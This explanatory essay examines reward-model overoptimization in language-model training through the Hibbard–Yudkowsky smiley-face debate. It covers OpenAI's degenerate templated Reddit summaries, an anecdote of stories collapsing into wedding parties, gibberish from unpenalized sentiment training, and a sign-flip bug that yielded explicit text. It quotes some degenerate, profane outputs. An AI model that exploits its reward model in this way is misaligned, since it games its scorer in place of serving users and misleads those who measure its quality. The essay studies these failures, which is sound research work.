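# What text that exploits language model reward models looks like, and what it says about the smiley-face thought experiment

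## The smiley-face prediction and how reward models are trained

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a piece of text and outputs a single number predicting how much people would like it. Chatbot developers use reward models because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. They train the reward model on a limited set of human ratings, then use it to score the far larger number of answers that a language model writes in training. This training pushes the language model toward whatever scores well. Its answers improve up to a point, after which they get worse even though their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

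The text that such training produces bears on a dispute from the 2000s, when two writers on AI argued over what a very powerful machine would do if it pursued a concept of human happiness that it had learned from examples. One of them predicted a galaxy full of tiny smiley faces. Neither had a trained system to test the prediction on. A reward model is also a concept learned from examples. Developers train language models intensively to satisfy it, and anyone can read the text that results.

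### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's answer

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made the proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*. He rejected governing intelligent machines by laws like Isaac Asimov's, since laws are ambiguous and a super-intelligent machine could search them for loopholes as a lawyer would. He wanted instead to give machines an emotion, love for all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned recognition into far more capable machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforces what the machine has just done and unhappiness discourages it. Hibbard did see a danger in reducing these values to one number, because a machine that maximized average happiness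 might score higher if unhappy people died.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the plan would be fatal. In an early version of his objection, from a May 2003 mailing-list exchange that Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered, he wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a value defined by happy faces and voices. He thought the plan would seem to work until the machine had the physical means to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard answered that any intelligent mind builds a rich model of the world around its simple values. He gave the example of a baby, who starts out valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and ends up loving its mother. He also said that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

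By 2006 smiley faces had replaced the dolls as the example. Yudkowsky (2008) used them to argue against Hibbard's plan in a chapter of the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Hibbard read a draft of the chapter in 2006. A neural network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a human smile. If a machine used that network as its values and had the power to act on them, Yudkowsky asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

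In an annoyed email of 5 June, Hibbard (2006) wrote that people who could build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer of human expressions more accurate than any living person, and that Yudkowsky had no business assuming one that "cannot make discriminations that are trivial to current humans". Hibbard's public response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine that was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley from a face.

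Yudkowsky replied to that charge in an email of 12 June 2006, granting that a superintelligence could tell smileys from smiles. An ordinary neural network could do so too, because telling two pictures apart only requires checking whether two strings of ones and zeros are equal. Sorting pictures into "smile" and "not a smile" also requires a rule, which the pictures don't contain.

Yudkowsky worked this out at length in the essay *Magical Categories*, using two small datasets. In the first, a human has labelled three smiles as positive examples and an assortment of frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The second contains what the machine encounters once it has grown powerful: another smile, more frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories and some molecular smiley faces. One rule that fits every label in the first dataset excludes the molecular smileys, and another rule that fits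 equally well includes them. Since no molecular smiley was labelled, which rule the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to extend examples in one way and not another.

The essay also calculates how many ways there are to divide images into smiles and everything else. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining divisions, but any feasible number of labelled images would still leave an enormous number. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, which he says may not be true, about a US Army network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network passed a test on 100 photographs it had never seen, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and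 the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

Yudkowsky has the better argument on the charge of contradiction. The knowledge a machine plans with can be separate from the rule it uses to score outcomes, and improving the knowledge doesn't improve the rule. The 2001 proposal separated them by design, since a simple machine would learn the rule and engineers would then freeze it. Hibbard gave up the frozen rule almost at once, rejecting hard-wired recognition in an email of 7 June 2006 in favor of recognition that keeps learning, an idea he had already published in 2004.

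Hibbard also had a stronger argument, which is less well known than the smiley faces. On 15 June 2006 he pointed out that people must agree very widely about how to classify things, or they could not understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent machine that is rewarded for agreeing with humans about categories will learn to agree with them, and humans are close to unanimous that a molecular smiley is not a human being. Counting the possible rules proves that an enormous number of bad ones exist, but it does not refute Hibbard's argument, because it does not prove that a learner trained on human judgments will arrive at one of them. Yudkowsky's best answer, which he had already written on 6 June (Yudkowsky, 2006), was that a young machine cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody ever corrects it about them, and once it can make them, a vast number of smileys outweighs the frowns of its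 makers. That leaves an empirical question about how learned scorers extend human labels to cases that no human has labelled.

*Magical Categories* also argues that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile would, once powerful enough, wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. The fault in that case is the choice of smiles as the goal, rather than a badly learned category. Hibbard eventually abandoned his proposal over a related problem. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he accepted that his machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still held that the smiley-face claim was wrong, and called it moot.

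### Three claims in the smiley-face picture

According to the smiley-face picture, whatever maximizes a learned concept will be degenerate, and people would not recognize it as an instance of the concept. This view combines three claims.

1. A learned scorer gives its highest scores to things outside the category that its makers intended.
2. Humans would not recognize those things as instances of the category.
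3. A strong optimizer will produce them.

Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others. The micromachined mannequins would be an example of claim 1 but leave claim 2 in some doubt, since a good enough mannequin looks like a happy person. A later objection to claim 2 depends on which image a face recognizer scores as most face-like. Claims 1 and 2 are about the optimum, the highest-scoring of all possible things, whether or not any search would find it, while claim 3 is about the search. A scorer could have a grotesque optimum that no practical training run gets near, in which case claims 1 and 2 would hold and claim 3 would fail.

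Each part of the story has a counterpart in language model training. The learned scorer is the reward model, and the intended category is roughly good answers to the user's request. The optimizer is the training process that changes the language model to score well. Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy".

### From human choices to a score

A reward model is trained on comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one without grading either. The reward model is usually itself a language model with a small addition. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-3 and added a "scalar head", an output that gives one number for the whole answer.

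Write r(A) for the number that the reward model gives to answer A. A formula turns two such numbers into a prediction about the person's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) credits to work from 1952. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the person picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

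Training compares the prediction with the person's actual choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to that choice. If the person picked A, the penalty is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the two scores a little. If the person picked B, to which the reward model had assigned a probability of only 27%, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes the gap the other way almost three times as hard. Repeating this over tens of thousands of comparisons produces a function that scores any string of text, including strings that no person has ever compared with anything.

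The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 8 means nothing on its own. A strange output's score can be called "high" only in comparison with the score of a reference answer, which is a good ordinary answer to the same prompt.

The comparisons also cover only the kind of text that language models were writing when the data was collected. Human choices constrain the scores on that text, but elsewhere the scores depend on how the reward model happens to generalize. This is the situation of Yudkowsky's second dataset, since pairs of ordinary answers contain no molecular smileys. A difference in Hibbard's favor is that a reward model begins as a language model that has already learned a great deal from human writing, so which rule it learns, among all those that fit the labels, is not arbitrary.

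### Training the policy against the score

Once the reward model is finished, people are no longer involved in the training. For each new prompt, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy. Best-of-n sampling, a cruder method, doesn't change the policy. It generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

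KL divergence measures how far optimization has moved the policy's outputs from those of the starting model. It is the average, over answers from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of zero means the policy hasn't changed, while at 10 nats a typical answer is about 22,000 times more likely than it was at the start.

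Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. It is unclear how much this penalty helps. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found no such gain. In their runs, the penalty acted like stopping training early, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings.

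### What the overoptimization curves measure

Overoptimization is training past the point where a rising reward-model score still means better text. It happens because the score is an imperfect measure of quality. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. As Lambert explains, an overoptimized policy has become better at what it was trained for, even on new prompts.

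Finding when the turn comes requires measuring the text's true quality at every stage, and collecting enough human judgments to do that costs too much. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the resulting answers with the gold model, which played no part in the optimization.

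The proxy score climbed throughout. The gold score climbed, reached a peak and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β for constants fitted to each set-up, the gold score followed two simple formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly the damage builds up. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to that of the untrained policy at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it falls back to that level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, so the decline is more drawn out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

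Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This comparison covers only two sizes, but it doesn't support the idea that a more capable policy automatically overoptimizes a given reward model more.

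The fall in the gold score matters for claim 1. If a proxy score were just the true score plus well-behaved random error, unrelated to the true score, picking high proxy scores would partly pick lucky errors. Quality would rise more slowly than the proxy suggested, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed true scores with errors that are either normal or very small, yet the gold scores they measured fell. So either the errors are not well behaved, or they are not just random noise. For example, the proxy might systematically overrate a kind of answer that optimization then selects for.

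*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives some evidence that the shape doesn't come from using one reward model to check another. It studies methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and it measures quality by how often GPT-4 judged the policy's answer better than the one in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

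None of these curves shows what the text looks like. The gold score could drop by the same amount whether the answers were padded to twice their useful length or had turned into strings of symbols. A high KL divergence does not mean the text is unreadable either. If a policy learned to open every answer with one polite sentence that the starting model would have used once in 500 million answers, its KL divergence would be at least 20 nats, but its answers would still be readable. The gold model is also a learned scorer and makes mistakes, so text that both models overrate would appear on the graph as an improvement.

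Learning anything about claim 2 requires reading the outputs and looking for exploits, which are outputs that the reward model scores above better ones. Lambert mentions two very different kinds. The first is wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful, which I will call readable exploits because they are written in ordinary language. The second is rare tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text) repeated because they happen to raise the score. I will call these nonsense exploits, since any human reader would call them gibberish. Four questions sort the known cases more finely.

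If the text is fluent, that is some evidence against claim 2, because a reader can at least see an attempt at an answer.

Fluent text can fail to answer the prompt by drifting to a subject that nobody raised. Such text is easy to read but well outside the category of good answers.

If human raters like a bad answer that the reward model scores highly, the model may have learned their taste correctly, and the problem is that their taste was the wrong target. This resembles the machine with a perfect concept of a smile. If raters dislike the answer, the concept the model learned differs from the human one, as claim 1 predicts.

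A policy can exploit a reward model slightly differently in every answer, or it can give the same text in response to every prompt. The second behavior is the closest a language model comes to tiling the galaxy with smiley faces.

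## OpenAI's overoptimized summaries of Reddit posts

In 2020 OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and published what happened when the training went too far. The summaries got better, then worse, and eventually all followed one misspelled, profane template.

### The task and the reward models

Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships. The models had to write summaries of under 48 tokens, and a good summary would convey the post to someone who could read only the summary.

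According to OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, about 80 contractors, paid by the hour, compared pairs of summaries. On a subset that both groups labelled, the contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Careless labelling is therefore unlikely to explain what followed. The researchers told the contractors that a summary should serve the same purpose as the post, so if the post asked for advice, the summary should too.

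The reward models had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters. Each began as a language model already trained to imitate the human-written summaries (the "supervised model"). The researchers shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, which makes those summaries the reference answers here. Ordinary training against these reward models worked well. Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after correcting for length.

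### How far the optimization went

Stiennon and colleagues included a KL penalty to discourage the policy from settling on a single kind of output and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. They varied the penalty to train a series of policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, some lightly optimized and some heavily. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

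OpenAI's released comparisons label these policies with KL divergences of 2, 6, 9, 22, 69 and 260, which *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists in an appendix. The 2020 paper calls the last of these the "KL 250 model". Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, as in the curves that Gao and colleagues later measured, except that here people judged the summaries. At the far end, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

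OpenAI also reported that the best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written summaries, so quality peaked at about the point where the policy began to outscore nearly all of them.

A divergence of 260 nats is very large for such short texts. It averages 5.4 nats over each of 48 tokens, which makes a typical token more than 200 times as likely as under the supervised model. OpenAI's final policies moved only 14 and 18 nats. The earlier reward model was trained on comparisons in which no summary came from a policy more than about 3 nats from its starting point, so at 260 nats it was scoring text far outside its training distribution. Stiennon and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a policy further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling does for the same reward, so the figure somewhat exaggerates the strength of the optimization.

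The researchers saw the same failure when they optimized against ROUGE, a formula that measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner than it did with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

### One template for every post

The blog post shows summaries of one Reddit post from different stages of training. In the Reddit post, a 28-year-old man who surfs and snowboards asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The supervised model's summary ends "Is it too late for me to be a gymnaste?!" At 9 nats the ending is "Is it too late for me given I live in San Jose CA?" The man does live there, but the summary makes that a reason it might be too late. At 260 nats the summary brings up logistics and a policy, neither of which the man mentioned. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics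 reasons" and ends "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls".

An appendix to the paper shows eight such summaries next to human-written ones. In one case, somebody's fridge had been broken for a month and "the landlord hasn't repaired it after numerous discussions". The overoptimized version begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" After some words about harm to the lease, it ends "want change this dumbass shitty ass landlord behavior now please pls halp".

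Another person wrote "People won't stop asking about the old scars on my arms" and wanted a polite way to stop them. The policy's summary was "people insistently inquire about old self-harm scars despite tried compromise measures???" This was followed by a request for help in changing "this dumbass shitty ass behavior of mine", which wrongly blames the poster instead of the people asking about the scars.

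The eight summaries have the same parts in the same order, except that only four of them contain the invented verb:

| Part of the template | Wording | Summaries out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody behaves obstinately | "stubbornly" in six, "insistently" and "obsessively" in one each | 8 |
| An invented verb | "postponees" | 4 |
| An obstacle, usually a failed compromise | "despite", with "???" at the end of the phrase | 8 |
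| Harm to some part of life | "negatively effecting" | 8 |
| An invented adverb | "thoghtwise" or "thoght wise" | 8 |
| Swearing | "dumbass", with "shitty ass" in five | 8 |
| A plea at the end | some mix of "pls", "please", "help" and "halp"; "pls halp" in five | 8 |

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay on how trained language models fall into a few stock outputs, calls the template impressive for how well it compresses almost any advice post. The template has slots for the difficult person, what they keep doing, and the damage it causes. Complaints about boyfriends, landlords and bosses, which were common in the data, fit these slots well.

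The paper describes the samples as long and of low quality, but says they "do still reflect the rough gist of the post". Judging by the human-written summaries, that seems right for about half of them. The summaries about the fridge, the scars, a roommate who pockets rent and a girlfriend who still talks to her ex keep the main point, but the others lose it. One person had left a password saved on a work computer, and their replacement now watched Netflix all day. The policy's summary says that an employee "stubbornly postponees replacement". A girlfriend who hides what she does on social networks becomes one who snoops. Somebody who was laid off, is in debt and can't find the motivation to look for work becomes a "kid" who puts off job-hunting and has a "selfish/lazy attitude". In these cases the policy seems to have changed the story to fit its template, which always includes a complaint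 about somebody stubborn.

The paper does not say how the researchers picked the eight. The released data contain a larger sample, in which Huang and colleagues count 740 comparisons between this policy's summaries and human-written ones.

### Where the pleas for help may have come from

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models directly, without training a policy. They built pairs in which one summary was meant to be better than the other, and counted how often each reward model scored the better one higher. Five of the tests are the most useful here:

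| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B model correct | 6.7B model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same, with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Title of the post | A random title | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Title of the post | The same title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human-written summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| Human-written summary, r/tifu only | The same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

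The last test used posts from r/tifu, a section of Reddit where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. "What should I do?" doesn't belong in a summary of these posts, but the smaller reward model scored the summary with the question higher about two times in three. The larger model usually scored the summary without it higher.

A likely reason is that the smaller model learned a shortcut. Many of the posts asked for advice, and the labelers had instructions to favor summaries that did the same. A model that scored requests for advice highly would predict most of their choices correctly, even if it ignored whether the post contained a request. Summaries also ask for advice at low levels of optimization, where this is harmless. In OpenAI's *summarize from feedback*, the data and code released with the paper, a summary from a policy at 10 nats ends "need info on what to do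 with this.. thanks :)". The post's author had been in a car accident and really was asking for help.

All this fits the "pls halp" endings but doesn't prove what caused them. The overoptimized policy trained against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, and the tested reward model may well be its successor. The two would have shared most of their training comparisons, since the researchers trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. But they also found that data order and random starting values affected the resulting model.

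A reproduction of the experiment by Huang and colleagues adds some support. They trained new reward models on OpenAI's released comparisons, starting from Pythia, a different family of language models. Two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached about 50 and 85 nats. Both runs did well on the training objective, even after the KL penalty, but the judge, GPT-3.5, chose their summaries over the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had begun to run its words together. The one example the paper prints starts "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia" and ends "Opinionsandadvicewouldbegreatlyappreciated".

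The same human comparisons, used with different models, again led to a closing request for advice, but without the swearing or "postponees". I would guess that the request comes from the comparisons and the rest from chance in the particular run, but there is only one printed example from the second experiment.

The tests don't explain the template's other parts. The reward model may have given extra points for "thoghtwise", or the word may have been in a summary that scored well for other reasons, so that training reinforced the whole summary, including the misspelling. Correcting the spelling and scoring the summaries again would distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

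Length probably played a part too. The smaller reward model preferred human-improved summaries to the originals 87% of the time when the edits made them longer, but 64% of the time when the edits made them shorter. Human judges showed a smaller gap (89% and 76%). The policy had little room to exploit this by padding because summaries were limited to 48 tokens, whereas chatbots can pad much more freely.

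The table also shows that a larger reward model isn't always safer. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did well on the stray question but far worse than the smaller model on the doubled title. Hibbard had expected a sufficiently capable recognizer to avoid mistakes that are obvious to any human. Both reward models were very good at noticing when a summary had swapped people's roles, but they still overrated text that no labeler would have chosen.

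### Readable, on topic and disliked

The overoptimized summaries are hard to classify as either readable or nonsense exploits. Their grammar is broken, two of the recurring words don't exist, and nobody writes like this. But a reader can guess what both words mean, nearly every word is ordinary English, and people do type things like "pls halp" online. Someone who came across one of these summaries would probably take it for a bad summary of a complaint, which is some evidence against claim 2, that humans would not recognize the result as an instance of the category at all.

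The summaries also stay on topic, so the policy was still using the content of each post. Even the one that leaves out the Netflix story is about an employee and a replacement at work.

Human raters disliked the result, so the reward model's scores no longer matched the judgments of the people who trained it, as claim 1 predicts. This differs from a case where a reward model learns people's taste correctly but their taste is the wrong target. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites the experiment as an example of text that scores very highly with the reward model and badly with human raters. The experiment is weaker evidence about which text would score highest. The template came from one training run with a weak KL penalty, and some other string, perhaps a much stranger one, may score higher still.

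*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) describes the typical signs of reward hacking in summarization as wordiness, too much hedging and a flattened style. "Dumbass shitty ass policy" is nearly the opposite, so the swearing probably reflects this particular reward model and training run more than summaries in general.

The summaries most resemble the smiley faces in their repetition. The policy began by writing varied summaries but ended up giving eight unrelated posts the same kind of opening, the same misspellings and the same plea. The outputs were not identical, because each still included a detail from its post, such as the landlord, the fridge or the girlfriend.

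## Models trained on sentiment: wedding parties and a flipped sign

Even the worst of the "pls halp" summaries kept some detail from the original post. OpenAI also trained models on a less constrained task, continuing a story so that it sounds happy. This comes close to Hibbard's plan, since the reward model learned to recognize happiness from examples.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a version of GPT-2 continue short excerpts from books for 24 tokens. Paid labelers saw four continuations at a time and picked the most "positive and happy" one. After training on 5,000 such choices, with the KL divergence held near 10 nats, the policy beat the untrained model in 88% of comparisons.

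The paper prints nine random continuations by this policy, three for each of three excerpts, and seven of them mention a smile. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, and the officer smiles at them in all three continuations. In another, the untrained model had a character say "I will not fight", while the trained policy wrote that "Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back." The untrained model's nine continuations contain no smiles. Light training on a learned measure of happy text thus produced smiling faces, on people in stories that still made sense. However, nine is a small sample, and a smile is a sensible way to cheer up a story in 24 tokens.

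### Every story leads to a wedding

Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors, later described a case in which training of this kind went too far. His account appears in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, published in November 2022 by the pseudonymous author janus. While Christiano was at OpenAI, researchers there accidentally overoptimized a GPT policy against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever prompt they gave it, the continuation ended up describing a wedding party. The story usually led to the party in a reasonable way, but at least once the policy ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding party.

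This story is an anecdote that janus retold as "something like this". OpenAI never wrote it up, so there are no published samples, scores or KL divergences to check. The researchers tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, and as far as Christiano knew, nobody at OpenAI looked into it further. In the story's favor, Christiano commented under the essay and explained the weddings without disputing the account.

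He thought the reward model was a weak predictor of sentiment, and probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would then be the highest-scoring continuation no matter how the story began.

A sentiment score like this can measure how sure a classifier is that a text is happy more than how happy the text is. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive, which is the logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative". The log odds are 3.5 when the classifier is 97% sure and 6.9 when it is 99.9% sure. A policy can therefore raise its score by making a story more clearly happy without making it happier. Parents whose sick child recovers may be happier than any wedding guest, but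 a story about them has to mention the illness, which could make the classifier less sure. Nobody has said whether the reward model behind the weddings worked this way, though it would fit Christiano's explanation.

The explanation also accounts for a difference from the Reddit summaries. Whether a passage is happy doesn't depend on the prompt, so one topic can score highest for every prompt, whereas a summary is good only if it fits its post.

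### The same repetition in gibberish

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy against the Amazon classifier with no KL penalty. One excerpt broke off at "He had given her so much and she", and the policy continued it with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" It wrote exactly the same thing in both printed samples for each of the other two excerpts in the paper. A second policy, which earned a bonus for varied output, produced shuffled mixtures of "Liam", "instantly" and "Love this ride". Both policies averaged a score of about 8, which means the classifier assigned a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

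This classifier gave very high scores to text that no reader would call happy, as claims 1 and 2 predict. It was a small network trained on product reviews and applied to fiction, so it may have been easier to exploit than most reward models.

The wedding policy repeated itself too, but in good English. A KL penalty would explain the difference. Write ρ(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives to continuation y after prompt x, r(x, y) for the score, and β for the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy then gives each continuation a probability proportional to

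ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

One extra point of score therefore makes up for 1/β nats of improbability. Suppose a wedding scores 6 and a string of gibberish scores 8, but the gibberish is 100 nats less likely under the starting model. If β is 0.1, the two extra points make up for only 20 nats, and the policy writes about weddings. If β is 0.01, they make up for 200 nats, and the policy writes gibberish. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β is zero, the objective doesn't depend on the starting model.

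It's unclear from the anecdote whether the training used a penalty, or how strong it was. But Ziegler and colleagues expected unconstrained training on sentiment to produce incoherent text, so the fluent weddings suggest that something kept the policy's output close to ordinary fiction. If so, a wedding party was the highest-scoring text that still resembled a story, and the reward model may have scored some gibberish higher.

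### The section break

The section break interested janus as a possible small example of power-seeking, in the sense of moving to a position from which more outcomes are within reach. A break frees the policy from everything the story has established so far. janus made three predictions:

- The policy will break off more often when the story offers no short, plausible route to a wedding.
- It will do so more often if researchers optimize it further.
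- Other overoptimized models will behave in similar ways.

Nobody seems to have published a test of any of them, or a replication of the weddings.

The formula gives a simpler reason to expect the behavior in the first prediction. Novels contain section breaks, so the starting model gives them a reasonable probability. When a story is far from any wedding, a break may carry a smaller penalty in nats than a forced transition, and the policy would learn to use it without doing anything like a search for options.

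The closest evidence on the effect of further optimization is the policy with no KL penalty, which dropped its story in the middle of a sentence. But it then produced gibberish instead of a new story, and its reward came from a different scorer. The Reddit summaries stayed on topic, but that is only slight evidence against the prediction about other models, since a summary has to fit its post.

Later work tested the essay's broader suggestion that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's answers narrow and repetitive. Most of the essay's examples came from OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which janus later learned had probably not been trained with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from 2023, found that the results did not reproduce in text-davinci-003, which had been. Neither correction applies to the wedding parties, where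 the policy was overoptimized against a reward model.

### A model that pursued the worst-rated text

Ziegler and colleagues had another accident with sentiment, this time in the opposite direction. While reorganizing their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy earned more for text that people liked less. They would normally have expected this to produce incoherent output, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy kept writing natural language.

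The penalty probably still worked because its sign was flipped twice. The policy is supposed to maximize the score minus the penalty, r − β·KL. Reversing that whole quantity gives −r + β·KL, which rewards the policy for text that people dislike and for moving as far as possible from normal language. Reversing the penalty again gives −r − β·KL, which rewards text that is disliked but fluent.

The labelers' instructions said to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if their tone was positive. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving labelers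 something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly line worker stop production.

The flipped-sign model's text was maximally bad by the standard in the labelers' instructions, but not maximally unhappy. A person asked for the least happy continuation would probably write about a death or a betrayal. The labelers had a separate rule that ranked explicit text below all of that, and the reward model learned the rule. The reward model and the labelers both ranked explicit text lowest, so the bug is some evidence against claim 1, at least for text that stays close to natural language.

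Continued labeling may have helped to keep them in agreement. The remark about the Andon cord implies that labelers saw and judged the policy's output while it trained, whereas nobody corrects Yudkowsky's machine about molecular smileys. But because the sign was reversed, every label that marked explicit text as bad trained the policy more precisely to write such text.

### One answer in place of all the others

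Researchers usually look for degenerate text by reading one output at a time. That is enough to catch "These These These sound flowed", but it would miss the wedding policy, because a story that ends in a wedding is ordinary. The fault appears only when someone compares continuations of many different prompts and finds that they all end the same way.

This kind of collapse can happen even when the reward model has learned the concept well. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that when a language model is trained only to maximize reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring sequence, or spreads it among the sequences tied for the highest score. The result holds even if the reward is exactly right and the training explores every possible text. A policy trained only on the scores of a perfect judge of happy stories would therefore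 also repeat the single happiest one. The repetition alone isn't evidence of a flaw in the reward model, though the choice of weddings may be, as Christiano thought.

Christiano's comments on the essay also point out that such a reward leaves out people's preferences about the policy's outputs as a whole. A reward model scores one completion of one prompt, so its score cannot depend on what else the policy writes. A reader who enjoys a wedding at the end of one novel would not want every novel to end with one, but labelers who judge a few continuations of a single excerpt cannot express that preference.

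### Would a world of wedding parties be a happy one?

If a machine did to the world what the policy did to stories, a defender of Hibbard could say that it had understood happiness rather well. The people at a wedding party are happy for recognizable reasons, such as love, family and celebration. The policy wrote about an event that many people remember as one of the best days of their lives, rather than repeating "happy happy happy" or describing a row of grinning faces. It also usually made the wedding follow from the story. Endless weddings would be monotonous, but that seems a much smaller error than mistaking a molecular smiley for a person, and a reward for variety might correct it.

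In Yudkowsky's favor, his galaxy is horrifying partly because of what the smileys have replaced. A story about grief, exploration or revenge that turns into a wedding party is no longer that story, and the section break shows the policy abandoning a story that got in the way. A machine that treated people's lives like this would end whatever they cared about to make room for another wedding party. The resemblance to human happiness may also have come from the KL penalty. The machine in the thought experiment had no such tie to ordinary human life. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty, the text that their classifier rated as almost certainly positive had no happy people in it.

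The defense of Hibbard is stronger on whether humans would recognize the result as happiness. A single wedding party is a real instance of happiness, while a molecular smiley is worth nothing to anyone, so the weddings are evidence against claim 2 when the policy stays close to human writing. Yudkowsky's side is stronger on what would happen to everything else, because a reward that measures only how happy each scene looks gives a machine no reason to allow any other kind of life.

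## Longer answers, lists, formatting and hedging

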